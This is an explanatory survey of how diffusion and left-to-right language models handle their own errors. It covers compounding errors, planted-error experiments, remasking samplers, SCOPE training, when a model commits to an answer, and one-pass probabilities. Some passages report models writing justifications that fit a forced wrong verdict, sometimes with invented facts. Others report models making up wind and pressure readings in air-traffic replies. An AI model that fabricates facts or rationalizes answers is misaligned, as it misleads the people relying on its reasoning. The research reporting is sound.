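With feedback, the visible drafts also no longer record everything that passes between steps. One token from DiffusionGemma's vocabulary carries at most 18 bits, and a full list of probabilities can carry far more. But a program can save that list at every step, and Google DeepMind cites two analyses that found the feedback vectors correspond to readable tokens.

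## Do a diffusion model's own mistakes mislead it?

A diffusion model's own mistakes can mislead it, because it predicts new tokens from those it has already generated, right or wrong. Being able to revise tokens doesn't necessarily help. When researchers let one masked diffusion model replace its tokens, it kept most of the wrong ones and solved fewer maths problems, until they trained it briefly on its own errors. Left-to-right models have a related weakness, but the experiments measure it too differently to show which kind of model is affected more.

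### Why long left-to-right texts go wrong

A common argument against left-to-right generation is that errors compound. With accuracy p per step, the chance $p^t$ of completing t steps without a mistake shrinks towards zero. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this case in 2023 on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Solving for the number of steps at which the chance of a perfect run falls to s gives

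$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula, that a small gain in accuracy per step makes much longer tasks feasible. When accuracy rises from 99 to 99.9 percent per step, the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without a mistake rises from 69 to 693.

The argument assumes a constant error rate and no repair, and neither assumption holds in general. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a language model computing MD5, a standard checksum, through a long chain of dependent tool calls. The system made its arithmetic reliable by computing each basic operation several times and comparing the answers, and the paper presents the result as evidence against the pessimistic prediction from $p^t$. If each attempt fails independently 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least two of three attempts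 fail is about 0.03 percent. Taking the majority answer would then raise the number of steps that can be completed with an even chance of no error from 69 to about 2,300.

A long text can fail because of how the model was trained, as well as because its errors compound. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish these two causes in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. A network that always sees the correct earlier tokens during training can learn to predict the next one by a shortcut, without learning to plan. It then fails when it has to write the whole answer, even on problems like those it trained on.

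The own-error effect is a further problem, because it makes the error rate itself rise. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model of it. Let $\bar q$ be the error rate when everything so far is correct, and let c measure how much each earlier error adds. The error rate at step t is then roughly

$$q_t = \bar q + c\sum_{j<t} q_j = \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}.$$

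With $\bar q$ = 0.01 and c = 0.02 (invented values, since the paper doesn't estimate them from data), the error rate rises from 1 percent at the first step to 7 percent at the hundredth. The model makes about three mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if the rate stayed at 1 percent.

The chance of a perfect run is 37 percent in both cases, because the own-error effect can't begin until there has been an error. The effect therefore matters most for tasks that can tolerate a few mistakes. For the same reason, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives its limit on long reasoning only from error rates after a correct history. It also reports that the error rate in reasoning traces was 8.9 percent right after an error and 3.1 percent after a correct step. This fits the own-error effect, but hard stretches of a problem would produce the same pattern even if no error caused another, so planted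 errors are a clearer test.

### What planted errors do to left-to-right models

In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment, a turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The fall in accuracy after errors are planted therefore comes from new mistakes rather than an old one carried forward.

They suggest that the effect is a downside of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A model that continues a pattern of correct answers will also tend to continue a pattern of wrong ones. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step before answering did not remove the effect, but the trained reasoning of Qwen3's thinking models did.

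An old mistake can also do damage without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process a ledger of up to 400 records and number each one. With nothing added to its context, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. But when Serval raised one number in the model's history by 10, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. Each of those later steps would count as correct under the scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

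Other tests use the model's own answers. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about a video over several turns, and new clues sometimes contradicted an earlier answer. Fourteen open models repeated the refuted answer 29 to 65 percent of the time, and four leading commercial models did so 15 to 29 percent of the time. Removing one open model's earlier answers from its context helped, but telling it to ignore them did not (its accuracy fell from 58.0 to 54.7 percent).

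The effect isn't universal, though. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) had nine models play a controller over 36 turns, with either their own earlier replies or a real controller's in the history. Under simple prompts, the two histories gave indistinguishable results. Under an overloaded prompt, replies based on the model's own history got much worse within ten turns and never recovered, while those based on the real history stayed steady. However, after reading real transmissions that contained wind and pressure readings, the models included such readings in their own replies and made up the values.

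Thinking doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave 11 reasoning models failed attempts at a problem and asked them to solve it. Their accuracy fell on maths, science, coding and puzzles, though less for the leading models, and their new solutions resembled the failed ones. When one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, repeatedly revised its previous attempt, its answers got worse. The conflict with the Qwen3 result may be due to the different tasks. The planted errors in the running-sum experiment were answers to earlier questions, which the thinking models could ignore, while a failed attempt at the current problem looks useful.

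### Errors that spread in every direction

Exposure bias takes a different form in a masked diffusion model, because a wrong token affects every position that is still blank, including earlier ones, rather than only the text after it as in left-to-right generation. If a diffusion model fills in a wrong total at the end of a maths solution, it may then compute the working from that total.

Yao shows how a wrong word can mislead the network, using the sentence "I went to [ ] and visited the [ ] Tower". The smaller version of LLaDA2.1 gave "Eiffel" a probability of 0.97 in the second gap when the first contained "France", 0.82 when the first was blank, and 0.33 when it contained "banana". When the first gap contained "Japan", the model gave "Tokyo" a probability of 0.91. Tokyo has a famous tower, so this prediction is reasonable given "Japan". But if "Japan" was a mistake, "Tokyo" now makes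 it look right.

Yu and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model may become more confident in a wrong token as the words around it adapt to it. This feedback occurs only in models that read in both directions. They tested for it by asking LLaDA-8B to give its answer before its reasoning, to make an early, poorly supported answer more likely. The results on 200 maths problems give the idea little support. With the standard sampler, which can't undo an early mistake, accuracy was 56.0 percent with the answer first and 55.5 percent with the reasoning first. But the sampler fills in tokens by confidence rather than position, so asking for the answer first may not have made the model write it any earlier.

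Theory suggests that the type of diffusion matters. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic DLM+*, compare the drafts a model produces with the drafts it would meet if every earlier step had been perfect. If B is the distance between the two distributions, then after one more step

$$B_{\text{next}} \le \eta B + \rho,$$

where ρ is the most error that one step can add and η is the share of the existing error that survives the step. In masked diffusion η is about 1, because written tokens stay, so the limit rises by ρ at every step and reaches 100ρ after 100 steps. In uniform-state diffusion η is below 1, because any token can still change. If η is 0.9, the error never exceeds 10ρ. Summed over a run of T steps, the limit grows with T² for masked diffusion and with T for uniform-state diffusion.

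These are upper limits, and ρ need not be the same for both types. The paper also argues that uniform-state models are harder to train, so they may add more error at each step. In its experiments with small models, a masked model's samples had a perplexity of 43.0 after 1,024 steps, and the better of two older uniform-state models scored 52.0. The paper's own model, whose corruption process mostly swaps words for similar ones, scored 34.4. It needed a penalty on repetition to reach that score, because an earlier version kept returning to one topic and produced phrases such as "bone bone bone".

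Reading more of its own output can make a model less vulnerable to errors. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Non-Markovian Discrete Diffusion with Causal Language Models* that errors accumulate partly because each step uses only the latest draft. Their model also reads its earlier drafts, and it generated better text than the other discrete diffusion models they tested. It self-conditions more than those models in the broad sense, but it depends less on any single draft.

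### Training LLaDA on its own mistakes

The most direct evidence comes from Yu and colleagues' test of LLaDA-8B. The model kept 70.1 percent of its own wrong tokens, corrected 9.2 percent, and replaced the remaining fifth with other wrong tokens. Any token that differs from the original text counts as wrong in this test, so some of these "mistakes" may be harmless alternatives.

Maths problems have definite answers, so results on them are easier to interpret. On the 1,319 grade-school maths problems in the GSM8K test set, LLaDA-8B scored 55.3 percent with its standard sampler, which keeps each token fixed once it is written. It scored 48.0 percent with D3IM, the sampler that predicts every position again at each step, and using more steps did not close the gap.

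D3IM keeps the predictions in which the network is most confident, so it fails if the network is confident in the wrong ones. On one problem it made 274 changes, many of which switched the same position back and forth between a word and a line break. Replacing tokens directly caused most of the harm. On a subset of 200 problems, the standard sampler scored 59.5 percent and D3IM scored 47.0 percent. When D3IM could blank tokens but not replace them directly, its score rose to 63.0 percent.

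Yu and colleagues then gave the network practice with its own errors, using a method they call SCOPE:

1. The program hides a random part of a real text.
2. The network predicts the hidden tokens, and the program draws one for each gap at a high temperature, which produces more mistakes.
3. The program writes the 30 percent of these tokens with the highest confidence into the text and leaves the other gaps masked.
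4. The network reads the mixture and learns to recover the original text, both in the remaining gaps and where the program wrote the network's own tokens.

Half of the training examples used ordinary masking instead of this procedure. Training took 500 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and adjusted only a set of added weights equal to 0.6 percent of the model's size. Afterwards, the network kept its wrong tokens only 17.0 percent of the time and found the right token 50.2 percent of the time. The table shows GSM8K scores in percent, with 64 denoising steps.

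| Sampler | Original LLaDA-8B | After SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, tokens frozen | 55.3 | 52.8 |
| D3IM | 48.0 | 68.3 |
| ReMDM, confidence version | 54.8 | 52.5 |
| Tolerator | 65.4 | 65.7 |

The same amount of ordinary training left D3IM at 46.2 percent, so the gain came from training on errors rather than from extra training. The benefit was also specific to D3IM. SCOPE trains the network to replace one visible token directly with another, which ReMDM never does because it always blanks the token first.

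Other results make SCOPE look less necessary. Tolerator, an existing sampler that writes a full draft and then refines it, reached 65.4 percent without any training. On MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, the original model with its standard sampler did best at 256 steps, with 39.2 percent against 36.6 for SCOPE and D3IM. The experiments covered a single model, with one run per setting.

The starting score was also low for this model. Yu and colleagues wrote each maths answer as one block of 256 tokens, a setting in which confidence-based samplers work poorly. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) reports about 80 percent on GSM8K for the same model with blocks of 32 tokens, in around 50 passes and without revision. The two papers used different prompts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the long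 block may have caused a good part of the errors that SCOPE corrected.

A second experiment confirms that training and sampler have to fit each other, because training the model to correct its own mistakes helped only when the sampler stopped choosing at random which tokens to remask. Asada and Miwa (2026), in *Principled Self-Correction in Discrete Diffusion*, turned a left-to-right model with a billion parameters into a masked diffusion model and trained it to correct its own predictions over several rounds. They also replaced random remasking with a rule that favours uncertain tokens and tokens it has rarely revisited. Another language model rated how faithful the system's news summaries were to the articles, on a scale of 0 to 100. The original system scored 27.2, the training alone 25.7, the remasking rule alone 43.6, and the two together 47.5.

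### How much remasking helps

A sampler can turn doubtful tokens back into masks, which may be less risky than overwriting them. Several papers report that this improves existing models without further training. *MDPO* (2025), for example, chooses which tokens to remask using the highest confidence each position has reached so far, and reports consistent gains on LLaDA.

Frković and colleagues suspected that some of these gains came from comparisons with weak baselines. They tested three remasking methods with LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B on two maths and two programming benchmarks. Their baseline was Fast-dLLM, a sampler that fills every position where the model's confidence passes a threshold and never revises anything. With blocks of 32 tokens, the best remasking method, WINO, raised the top score by only 0.4 points on LLaDA and 0.5 on Dream, both within the margin of error. It also took up to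 1.3 times as long at the same threshold. With blocks of 128 tokens, WINO gained 1.3 and 1.5 points but still did worse than Fast-dLLM with 32-token blocks.

WINO hides each written token from the network and computes the token's probability from the rest of the text. If the probability is below a threshold, here 0.8, WINO remasks (blanks) the token. Hiding the token was essential, since remasking brought no gain when the network's confidence was measured with the token visible. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that the network tends to give high probability to whatever it has already written.

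Even so, on average 75 to 90 percent of the blanked tokens returned unchanged on LLaDA, and 80 to 95 percent on Dream. This is partly because of the threshold, since a token with a probability of 0.7 is blanked even though it is still the network's first choice. Many of the returning tokens were presumably correct, so these percentages aren't comparable to the 70.1 percent of wrong tokens that LLaDA kept in the other experiment.

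The model may also restore an old token because the neighbouring words still fit it, as happens when only one of Anna's two drinks is blank. Frković and colleagues tested this by also blanking the words next to each doubtful token, or the words written at about the same time. The old tokens did not return less often, and accuracy stayed the same or fell. Drawing the new token at random instead of taking the most probable one made little difference. They conclude that the network's predictions are the limit and that better remasking may require changes to training. The test covered only close neighbours, so more distant parts of the draft could still cause a token to return.

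Remasking helped more when the sampler was already making more mistakes. The remasking method WINO raised accuracy by about 3.2 points, with two extra passes, when added to a fast sampler that chooses at random which positions to fill. With tokens drawn at random, WINO raised the chance that a single answer was correct by about 2.6 points. But it also made the answers more alike, and the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was correct rose by only 0.7 points.

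In Yao's results, most of the errors that remasking fixed were in writing out the answer, not in the reasoning. On CMATH, a set of Chinese primary-school maths problems, replacing LLaDA2.1's editing step with remasking raised accuracy from 82.3 to 88.3 percent. In 155 of the 194 errors made with editing, the model had reached the right answer in its reasoning and then garbled it, for example by writing 188 for 18. Closer dependence on its own earlier text would have helped the model in these cases. Remasking repaired 92 of them, along with 12 reasoning errors, but it introduced 39 new errors.

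The improvement was much smaller or absent on other tasks. The score on an instruction-following test rose from 73.0 to 74.1 percent. Scores changed by less than half a point on nine of the 12 benchmarks, including another set of grade-school maths problems. The score on a programming benchmark fell from 64 to 61 percent, perhaps because the network gives low probabilities to some tokens that are necessary in the code. Yao chose the remasking settings partly on 100 of the CMATH test problems, which may have slightly inflated the result.

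### Why the two sets of results are hard to compare

LLaDA's 70.1 percent is not directly comparable with the 29 to 65 percent of refuted answers that open video models repeated. The video models had received a new clue against their answer and could have explained changing it, whereas LLaDA had no new information except its own token and made a single prediction at one position. LLaDA's test has no exact counterpart for left-to-right models, because they never predict a written token again during normal generation.

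The own-error effect has no close counterpart in the diffusion experiments either. Sinha and colleagues planted errors at known rates and measured accuracy on a new question, whereas Yu and colleagues measured whether a wrong token survives, and Frković and colleagues measured final scores. In Yao's sentence about the tower, a wrong word does spoil a prediction elsewhere, but that is only one example. The running-sum experiment included models with hundreds of billions of parameters, while the revision experiments used diffusion models with 16 billion or fewer, so they can't show whether size helps.

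The two sets of results share a cause and two partial remedies. Autoregressive and diffusion models both learn mainly from correct text, so they get little practice in recognizing errors in their input. Hiding earlier output helps both, whether by deleting past answers or by masking a token before evaluating it. Training that rewards the right result over continuing the existing text also helps, as in Qwen3's thinking models and SCOPE. A cleaner comparison would use one model that can generate text both ways, such as DiffusionGemma, and insert the same errors in each mode.

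### Overwriting a mistake or adding a correction

A reasoning model corrects a mistake by writing more. It might write that a total is 42, then add that it should be 48. The wrong number stays in its context and can still mislead it. *FoE* (2026) describes how one early error in a reasoning trace produces others, and finds that correcting a later error usually doesn't prevent new ones if the original remains. Correcting the original error is much more effective. The paper argues that longer reasoning can therefore lower accuracy, and that a reasoning model's first solution is often its best.

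Overwriting a wrong number also removes the record that it was wrong. If the rest of the context is unchanged, the network may make the same mistake again, as the returning tokens in the remasking experiments suggest. Left-to-right models can behave the same way. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes an experiment on small language models that used tools. Deleting a failed step and retrying from a clean context led to the most repeats of the failed call and did not raise the success rate. Adding a correct hint raised the rate of successful corrections from 35.6 percent to 78.7 percent. An uninformative hint raised it to 46.3 percent, so part of the benefit came from the interruption itself.

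The two methods also suit different mistakes. Overwriting works well for a wrong digit, unit or operator, because the rest of the text shows what belongs there. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that overwriting can't reorganise a whole line of reasoning. A written correction lets the model rework its reasoning by starting again with a different approach and referring to what went wrong. This uses extra tokens, and it works only if the model detects the mistake and gives the correction more weight than the original.

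A block diffusion model can overwrite a mistake while the block containing it is still open and add a correction in a later block after that block has closed.

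## When does a diffusion model settle on an answer?

On many tasks, a masked diffusion model settles on its final answer before it fills in most of the reasoning that precedes the answer in the text. How early this happens depends on the task, the canvas length and the rule for choosing which position to fill next. An early answer can be wrong, and the reasoning filled in around it can still matter.

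### Two kinds of commitment

Formal commitment is the point after which the sampler will not change a token. In standard masked diffusion, this happens when the sampler writes the token. Practical commitment is the point after which the leading answer stops changing, although it still could. It can come much earlier, because the model has a leading candidate on every pass, even while the answer slot is blank. Practical commitment can be identified only in hindsight, since a candidate that has led for 20 steps may lose its lead on the next.

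In *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, Kim and Choi (2026) measured both points in LaViDa, a masked diffusion model that answers questions about pictures. They used a canvas of 128 tokens and 64 denoising steps. The table gives averages for three sets of questions.

| Question set | Answer stops changing | Program writes the answer | Positions before the answer still blank when it stops changing |
|---|---|---|---|
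| V*Bench (finding small details) | step 6.4 | step 23.7 | 89.4% |
| M³CoT (reasoning in several steps) | step 0.9 | step 7.6 | 98.1% |
| ScienceQA (school science) | step 1.9 | step 12.1 | 96.2% |

On the two reasoning sets, the share of earlier positions still blank was above 95 percent for both right and wrong answers. Those positions include formatting as well as reasoning. When LaViDa had to write in blocks of eight tokens, its V*Bench answers didn't stop changing until step 53.8, when 1.7 percent of the earlier positions were still blank. Part of that delay comes from the measurement, which can't record a candidate answer until its block opens. Accuracy was similar, at 41.9 percent with one block and 39.8 percent with eight-token blocks.

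A diffusion model can also be committed in practice to text it has not yet written. *SAID* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a diffusion model write every second token of a reply, then filled the gaps five times with different random draws. The five versions were largely alike. The paper's sampler therefore uses most of its passes on half of the tokens, which nearly halved LLaDA-8B's running time on a programming benchmark without changing its score.

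Other models don't formally commit to any token until the end. The continuous sampler in *DSL-LLaDA* picks no tokens until its final step. DiffusionGemma can change any token until its canvas is finished. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) found that it withdrew at least one accepted token in 380 of 600 runs, but the median was only two withdrawals per run.

### Early answers and lost answers

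In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tracked LLaDA-8B's leading candidates on GSM8K problems that the model ended up answering correctly. The right answer had appeared by the halfway point in 97.2 percent of these cases when the model filled positions in random order, but in only 24.2 percent when it used confidence-based selection.

The confidence-based runs also used blocks of 32 tokens, while the random runs used a single block of 256, so block size may explain part of the difference. Placing the word "Answer:" near the end of the canvas raised the confidence-based figure to 75.8 percent. Much of the delay may therefore come from determining where the answer will go.

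An answer that appears early could still disappear, so a better test is to stop the run. The same paper's program, Prophet, fills all the remaining blanks at once when the leading candidates for the answer are far enough ahead of the runners-up. On GSM8K, it stopped after about 160 of 256 steps on average and scored 77.9 percent, compared with 77.1 percent for full runs, so the skipped steps had contributed little to the answers. Wrong answers, however, usually changed for the last time in the final fifth of the run.

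Some late changes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is a Feature*, found that LLaDA-8B, writing 128 tokens in 64 steps, had the right answer at some step on 80.5 percent of GSM8K problems but ended with it on 68.5 percent. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the figures were 40.2 and 27.4 percent. In one example, the model had the correct answer, 25, at step 55 but ended with 2. In the standard sampler, the leading candidate for a blank position can change, but a written token cannot, although the paper calls the effect overwriting.

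The higher figures overstate what the model loses because they count every intermediate guess that happened to be right, and those guesses can't be identified without the answer key. Voting across all steps raised the GSM8K score from 68.5 to 70.1 percent when later steps counted more, but lowered it to 68.0 percent when all steps counted equally.

Training can make answers steadier. Wang and colleagues rewarded LLaDA-8B for giving the same answer throughout a run, without showing it the correct answers. On Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, accuracy with 256 tokens rose from 19.9 to 53.5 percent.

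These results suggest that a stable answer is a sign of a correct one, at least in maths, but this may not hold for factual questions. Asaria and colleagues tested whether DiffusionGemma's confidence when it accepts tokens separates right answers from wrong ones. In maths, the right answer had higher confidence than the wrong one in about 75 percent of pairs. For factual questions the figure was 47 percent, no better than chance.

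### What decides the order

*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) describes two variants of confidence-based selection. One ranks positions by the gap between the two highest token probabilities and the other by the entropy of the full distribution, while the original method uses the highest probability. Like the original, both variants fill easy positions first, so they should fill in a hard answer later.

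In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) prompted LLaDA-8B to give its answer before its reasoning. When the answer was a sum of three numbers, the model had written it by about step 10 of 256. When the formula was (X − Y × Z) × W, it did not write the answer until about step 203. When the model had to fill positions from left to right, it wrote both answers by step 14.

This waiting protects the model when it has to give its answer first. That format lowered LLaDA's accuracy by at most 14 percent of its original level on three benchmarks, compared with up to 46 percent for Dream-7B, a diffusion model built from an autoregressive one, and up to 67 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model. But waiting isn't enough if the model can't do the calculation. In the paper's analysis of the hardest formula, only one answer was right.

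The model's confidence in a token also depends on the token's position in the text. *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that samplers that rank positions by uncertainty fill both ends of the text first, then work inwards. The ends are highly predictable, and the network tends to be more confident about positions next to tokens it can already see. When an extra token was inserted as an anchor, the samplers filled outwards from it.

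*Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) found a related bias toward nearby text. The models answered best when the relevant information was close to the blank. An early guess may therefore most influence the words around it, which the sampler is also likely to fill next. *Cord* (2026) lets the sampler be adjusted to favour positions either near existing tokens or far from them.

DiffusionGemma tends to settle on tokens from left to right, but not strictly. Asaria and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 for strict left-to-right order and 0 for no relation to position. Prose, code, maths and factual answers scored between 0.43 and 0.60, but JSON, a structured data format, scored −0.04.

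Confidence-based selection also makes the wording less varied. Suppose two customers order independently, and each has tea with probability 0.9 and coffee with probability 0.1. The program draws a drink for both, keeps the draw that had the higher probability, and blanks the other for the next pass. It keeps "coffee" only if it drew coffee twice, which has a probability of 0.01. The remaining drink, drawn on the next pass, is coffee with probability 0.1. The overall share of coffee is then

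$$\frac{0.01 + 0.1}{2} = 0.055,$$

or 5.5 percent instead of 10, even though the network's probabilities are perfect. The proof that order doesn't matter for a perfect model fails here, because the program chooses the position after seeing which token it drew. If it chooses the position beforehand, at random or by entropy, coffee keeps its 10 percent.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in Text Generated by Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, found the same effect in models with 120 million parameters. They measured the entropy of short word sequences, which is lower when phrases recur often. Confidence-based selection lowered this entropy below that of left-to-right generation, while random and entropy-based selection left it about the same. Most of the difference disappeared when the program redrew each token after choosing its position.

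The loss of variety concerns wording more than subject matter. Zhang and colleagues also compared ten released diffusion models with ten autoregressive ones, all with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The diffusion models had lower phrase entropy on average, but their texts differed more from one another in meaning. In the small-model experiments, this greater variety in meaning came from training with context on both sides of each gap.

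### Is the reasoning a justification after the fact?

If the program writes the answer early, the network reads it while producing the reasoning that is supposed to lead to it. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) calls a response "answer-first" when the program writes the answer before it has written half of the reasoning. On MATH-500 with a canvas of 512 tokens, 73.9 percent of LLaDA-8B's responses were answer-first. LLaDA got 27.5 percent of the problems right, so at least 46 percent of its responses must have had an early, wrong answer. The program doesn't always write the answers to hard problems late, because the network can be confident in a wrong answer.

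The order depends heavily on the model, canvas length and prompt. With a 512-token canvas, LLaDA-8B's median response had 77 percent of its reasoning positions filled in after the answer, compared with only 2 percent at 1,024 tokens. For Dream-7B, the median was 2 percent or less at every length tested. On GSM8K, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the share of answer-first responses from 15.9 to 24.5 percent.

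Yeom and colleagues caution that an early answer isn't necessarily a guess, because the network may have run several times on the full question before the program wrote it. Practical commitment can also precede formal commitment. On V*Bench, LaViDa's answer was stable for about 17 steps before the program wrote it. During those steps the answer was not yet a token in the network's input, so any reasoning the program wrote then was not conditioned on it, though the same internal computation may have shaped both.

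If the reasoning had no effect on the answer, delaying the answer until more of the reasoning had appeared could not improve it. Yeom and colleagues tested this with 640 maths questions, each with four options and a reserved slot for the chosen letter. They kept the slot blank until about halfway through the run. For comparison, they delayed a reasoning token that would otherwise have appeared at about the same time as the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

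| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| Dream-7B | 55.3 | 55.8 | 69.7 |

The reasoning therefore helps some answers while they are still undecided. With no delay, the program wrote the letter almost immediately, much earlier than in ordinary maths responses, so the benefit may not be the same size in free-form text.

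*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested for after-the-fact justification. LLaDA-8B received factual claims with evidence and had to return a true-or-false verdict with a short justification. It settled on the verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Devasier then held a wrong verdict in place and had the model write the justification around it. Another language model classified 44 percent of these justifications as contradicting the verdict and supporting the right answer, and the other 56 percent as supporting the wrong verdict, usually through faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts.

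Justifications also influenced verdicts. When Devasier supplied those justifications and left only the verdict blank, with giveaway words such as "true" hidden, LLaDA chose the right verdict 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 97.1 percent when people had written the justifications. A justification can't change a verdict that was fixed before it was written, but the same text would have affected a verdict that was still open.

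Delaying the verdict made fact-checking worse. Accuracy fell from 86.2 percent to 71.9 percent when the model had to write 90 percent of the justification first, because errors in the justification overturned correct verdicts. In maths, the intermediate results often contain information needed for the answer, but in Devasier's task the evidence was already in the prompt, so a few dozen words of the model's own text added more noise than information.

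Neither study inserted a wrong final answer into a maths problem to see whether the model would produce working that fit it, so how often that happens is unknown.

Left-to-right models may also settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. However, this early answer isn't yet a token that later steps condition on, as it is when a diffusion model fills in the answer before the reasoning.

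### Twenty questions

In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) use the game of twenty questions to show that a language model asked to think of an object need not settle on one. It can answer each question consistently with its earlier answers and wait until the player gives up to name an object that fits them. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object.

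In a small version, the object is a cat, a goldfish, a lemon or a brick, with equal probability, and the questions are "Is it an animal?" and "Does it have a tail?" A left-to-right model draws "Yes" to the first question with probability 0.5. If it does, the second answer must also be "Yes". The object is still undecided until the reveal, when the model draws "cat" or "goldfish" with probability 0.5 each.

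A masked diffusion model that writes the whole transcript, with the questions already in place, could fill in the object first. If it drew "goldfish", both answers would follow from that choice, and regenerating them would not change the object. For a perfect model, the two orders make a transcript with two yeses and a goldfish equally likely:

$$\underbrace{0.5 \times 1 \times 0.5}_{\text{answers first}} = \underbrace{0.25 \times 1 \times 1}_{\text{object first}} = 0.25.$$

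The finished transcript can't reveal which order the model used, but a record of the denoising steps can.

The object does not necessarily come first. At the start, each object has a probability of 0.25, while "Yes" and "No" have 0.5 each, so a rule that fills in the most probable word first would choose an answer before the object. The tendency to fill in the ends of a text early might favour the object, since the reveal comes last. A reserved slot might also help, as it did in Yeom and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment used maths questions, which have one right answer, whereas the choice of object is arbitrary. Drawing several answers in one pass could leave no object that fits them all, for example if the program draws "Yes" to both "Is it an animal?" and "Is it a fruit?"

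With a live questioner, the diffusion model can't fix the object first in this way, because it has to finish its first reply, which contains only "Yes", before the second question arrives. Even if the object appeared in an intermediate draft, it isn't in the model's input on the next turn. The model then has to find an object that fits its past answers, just as a left-to-right model does. Either kind of model can avoid this by writing the object in a private note before the first answer, provided the note stays in its context for the rest of the game.

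## Can a diffusion model give a probability without generating text?

A masked diffusion model can give the probability of a single token, such as "yes" in a blank after a question, in one pass before it has written anything. A left-to-right model can do the same. Longer answers usually take a diffusion model several passes, and the result can depend on the order in which the program reveals the tokens.

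### One blank, one pass

Suppose the input is "Will it rain? Answer: [ ]", where "[ ]" is a mask. The network runs once and returns a probability for every vocabulary entry, say 0.27 for "yes", 0.63 for "no" and 0.10 for everything else. If only "yes" and "no" count as answers, the program rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.3.

A left-to-right model given "Will it rain? Answer:" also returns a list of probabilities for the next token, so one-shot queries are not unique to diffusion models. Benchmarks rely on these queries for both kinds of model. Each answer in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, is a single token, and *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a diffusion model's score for such an answer is exact after one pass.

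What diffusion adds is that the blank can be anywhere, with text after it. Take "Will it rain? Answer: [ ]. We got soaked on the way home." If writers add the last sentence 20 percent of the time after "yes" and 2 percent of the time after "no", Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{soaked}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.02} = 0.81.$$

A perfect masked model returns 0.81 in one pass. A left-to-right model has to score the whole text once with "yes" in the blank and once with "no", then compare the two scores. This method is easy for two candidates but impractical for a whole vocabulary.

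This works best with mask symbols. In a uniform-state model, the blank has to hold a random token, and the network treats any later text on the same canvas as possible noise.

*Masks Can Be Distracting* found that adding masks after the prompt can make masked diffusion models much worse at using the relevant context. A one-pass probability may therefore also depend on how many masks follow the answer.

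### Longer answers

With two blanks, as in "Saturday: [ ]. Sunday: [ ].", one pass gives a separate probability for each day. If "rain" has probability 0.3 on each day, multiplying gives 0.09 for rain on both. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that this product assumes the hidden tokens are independent given the visible text. Wet days tend to come together, so the true figure might be 0.2. To find it, the program writes "rain" in Saturday's slot and runs the network again. If this gives 0.67 for Sunday, the probability of rain on both days is 0.3 × 0.67, or about 0.2. The second pass still isn't conditioned on the model's own output, because "rain" came from the question and not from a random draw.

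The same procedure gives the probability of any particular wording, but people often want the probability of a meaning. "Yes", "Probably" and "Take an umbrella" all predict rain, so the program would have to add up the probabilities of every reply that does. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion ways to fill three blanks. Left-to-right models have the same problem. People usually avoid it by offering a fixed set of answers or by sampling many replies and counting those that predict rain, but sampling requires generating text.

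Left-to-right models do have an advantage in scoring a given wording. Each of their predictions depends only on earlier tokens, so one pass over a finished text yields every factor of the chain rule. A masked diffusion model needs a new pass whenever another token becomes visible. If its sampler fills positions in random order, the text can also arise by many routes, and its probability is the average over all of them:

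$$p(x) = \frac{1}{L!}\sum_{\sigma} p_\sigma(x),$$

where $p_\sigma(x)$ is the product of the token probabilities in the order σ. Ten tokens have 3.6 million orders.

Researchers therefore usually settle for a lower bound, which averages the logarithms:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{L!}\sum_{\sigma} \log p_\sigma(x).$$

The right-hand side is the training loss with its sign reversed. Suppose a two-token text has a probability of 0.2 in one order and 0.05 in the other. Its true probability under the random-order sampler is 0.125, but the bound gives √(0.2 × 0.05) = 0.1. The bound would be exact if both orders gave the same probability, so the gap comes entirely from the difference between them.

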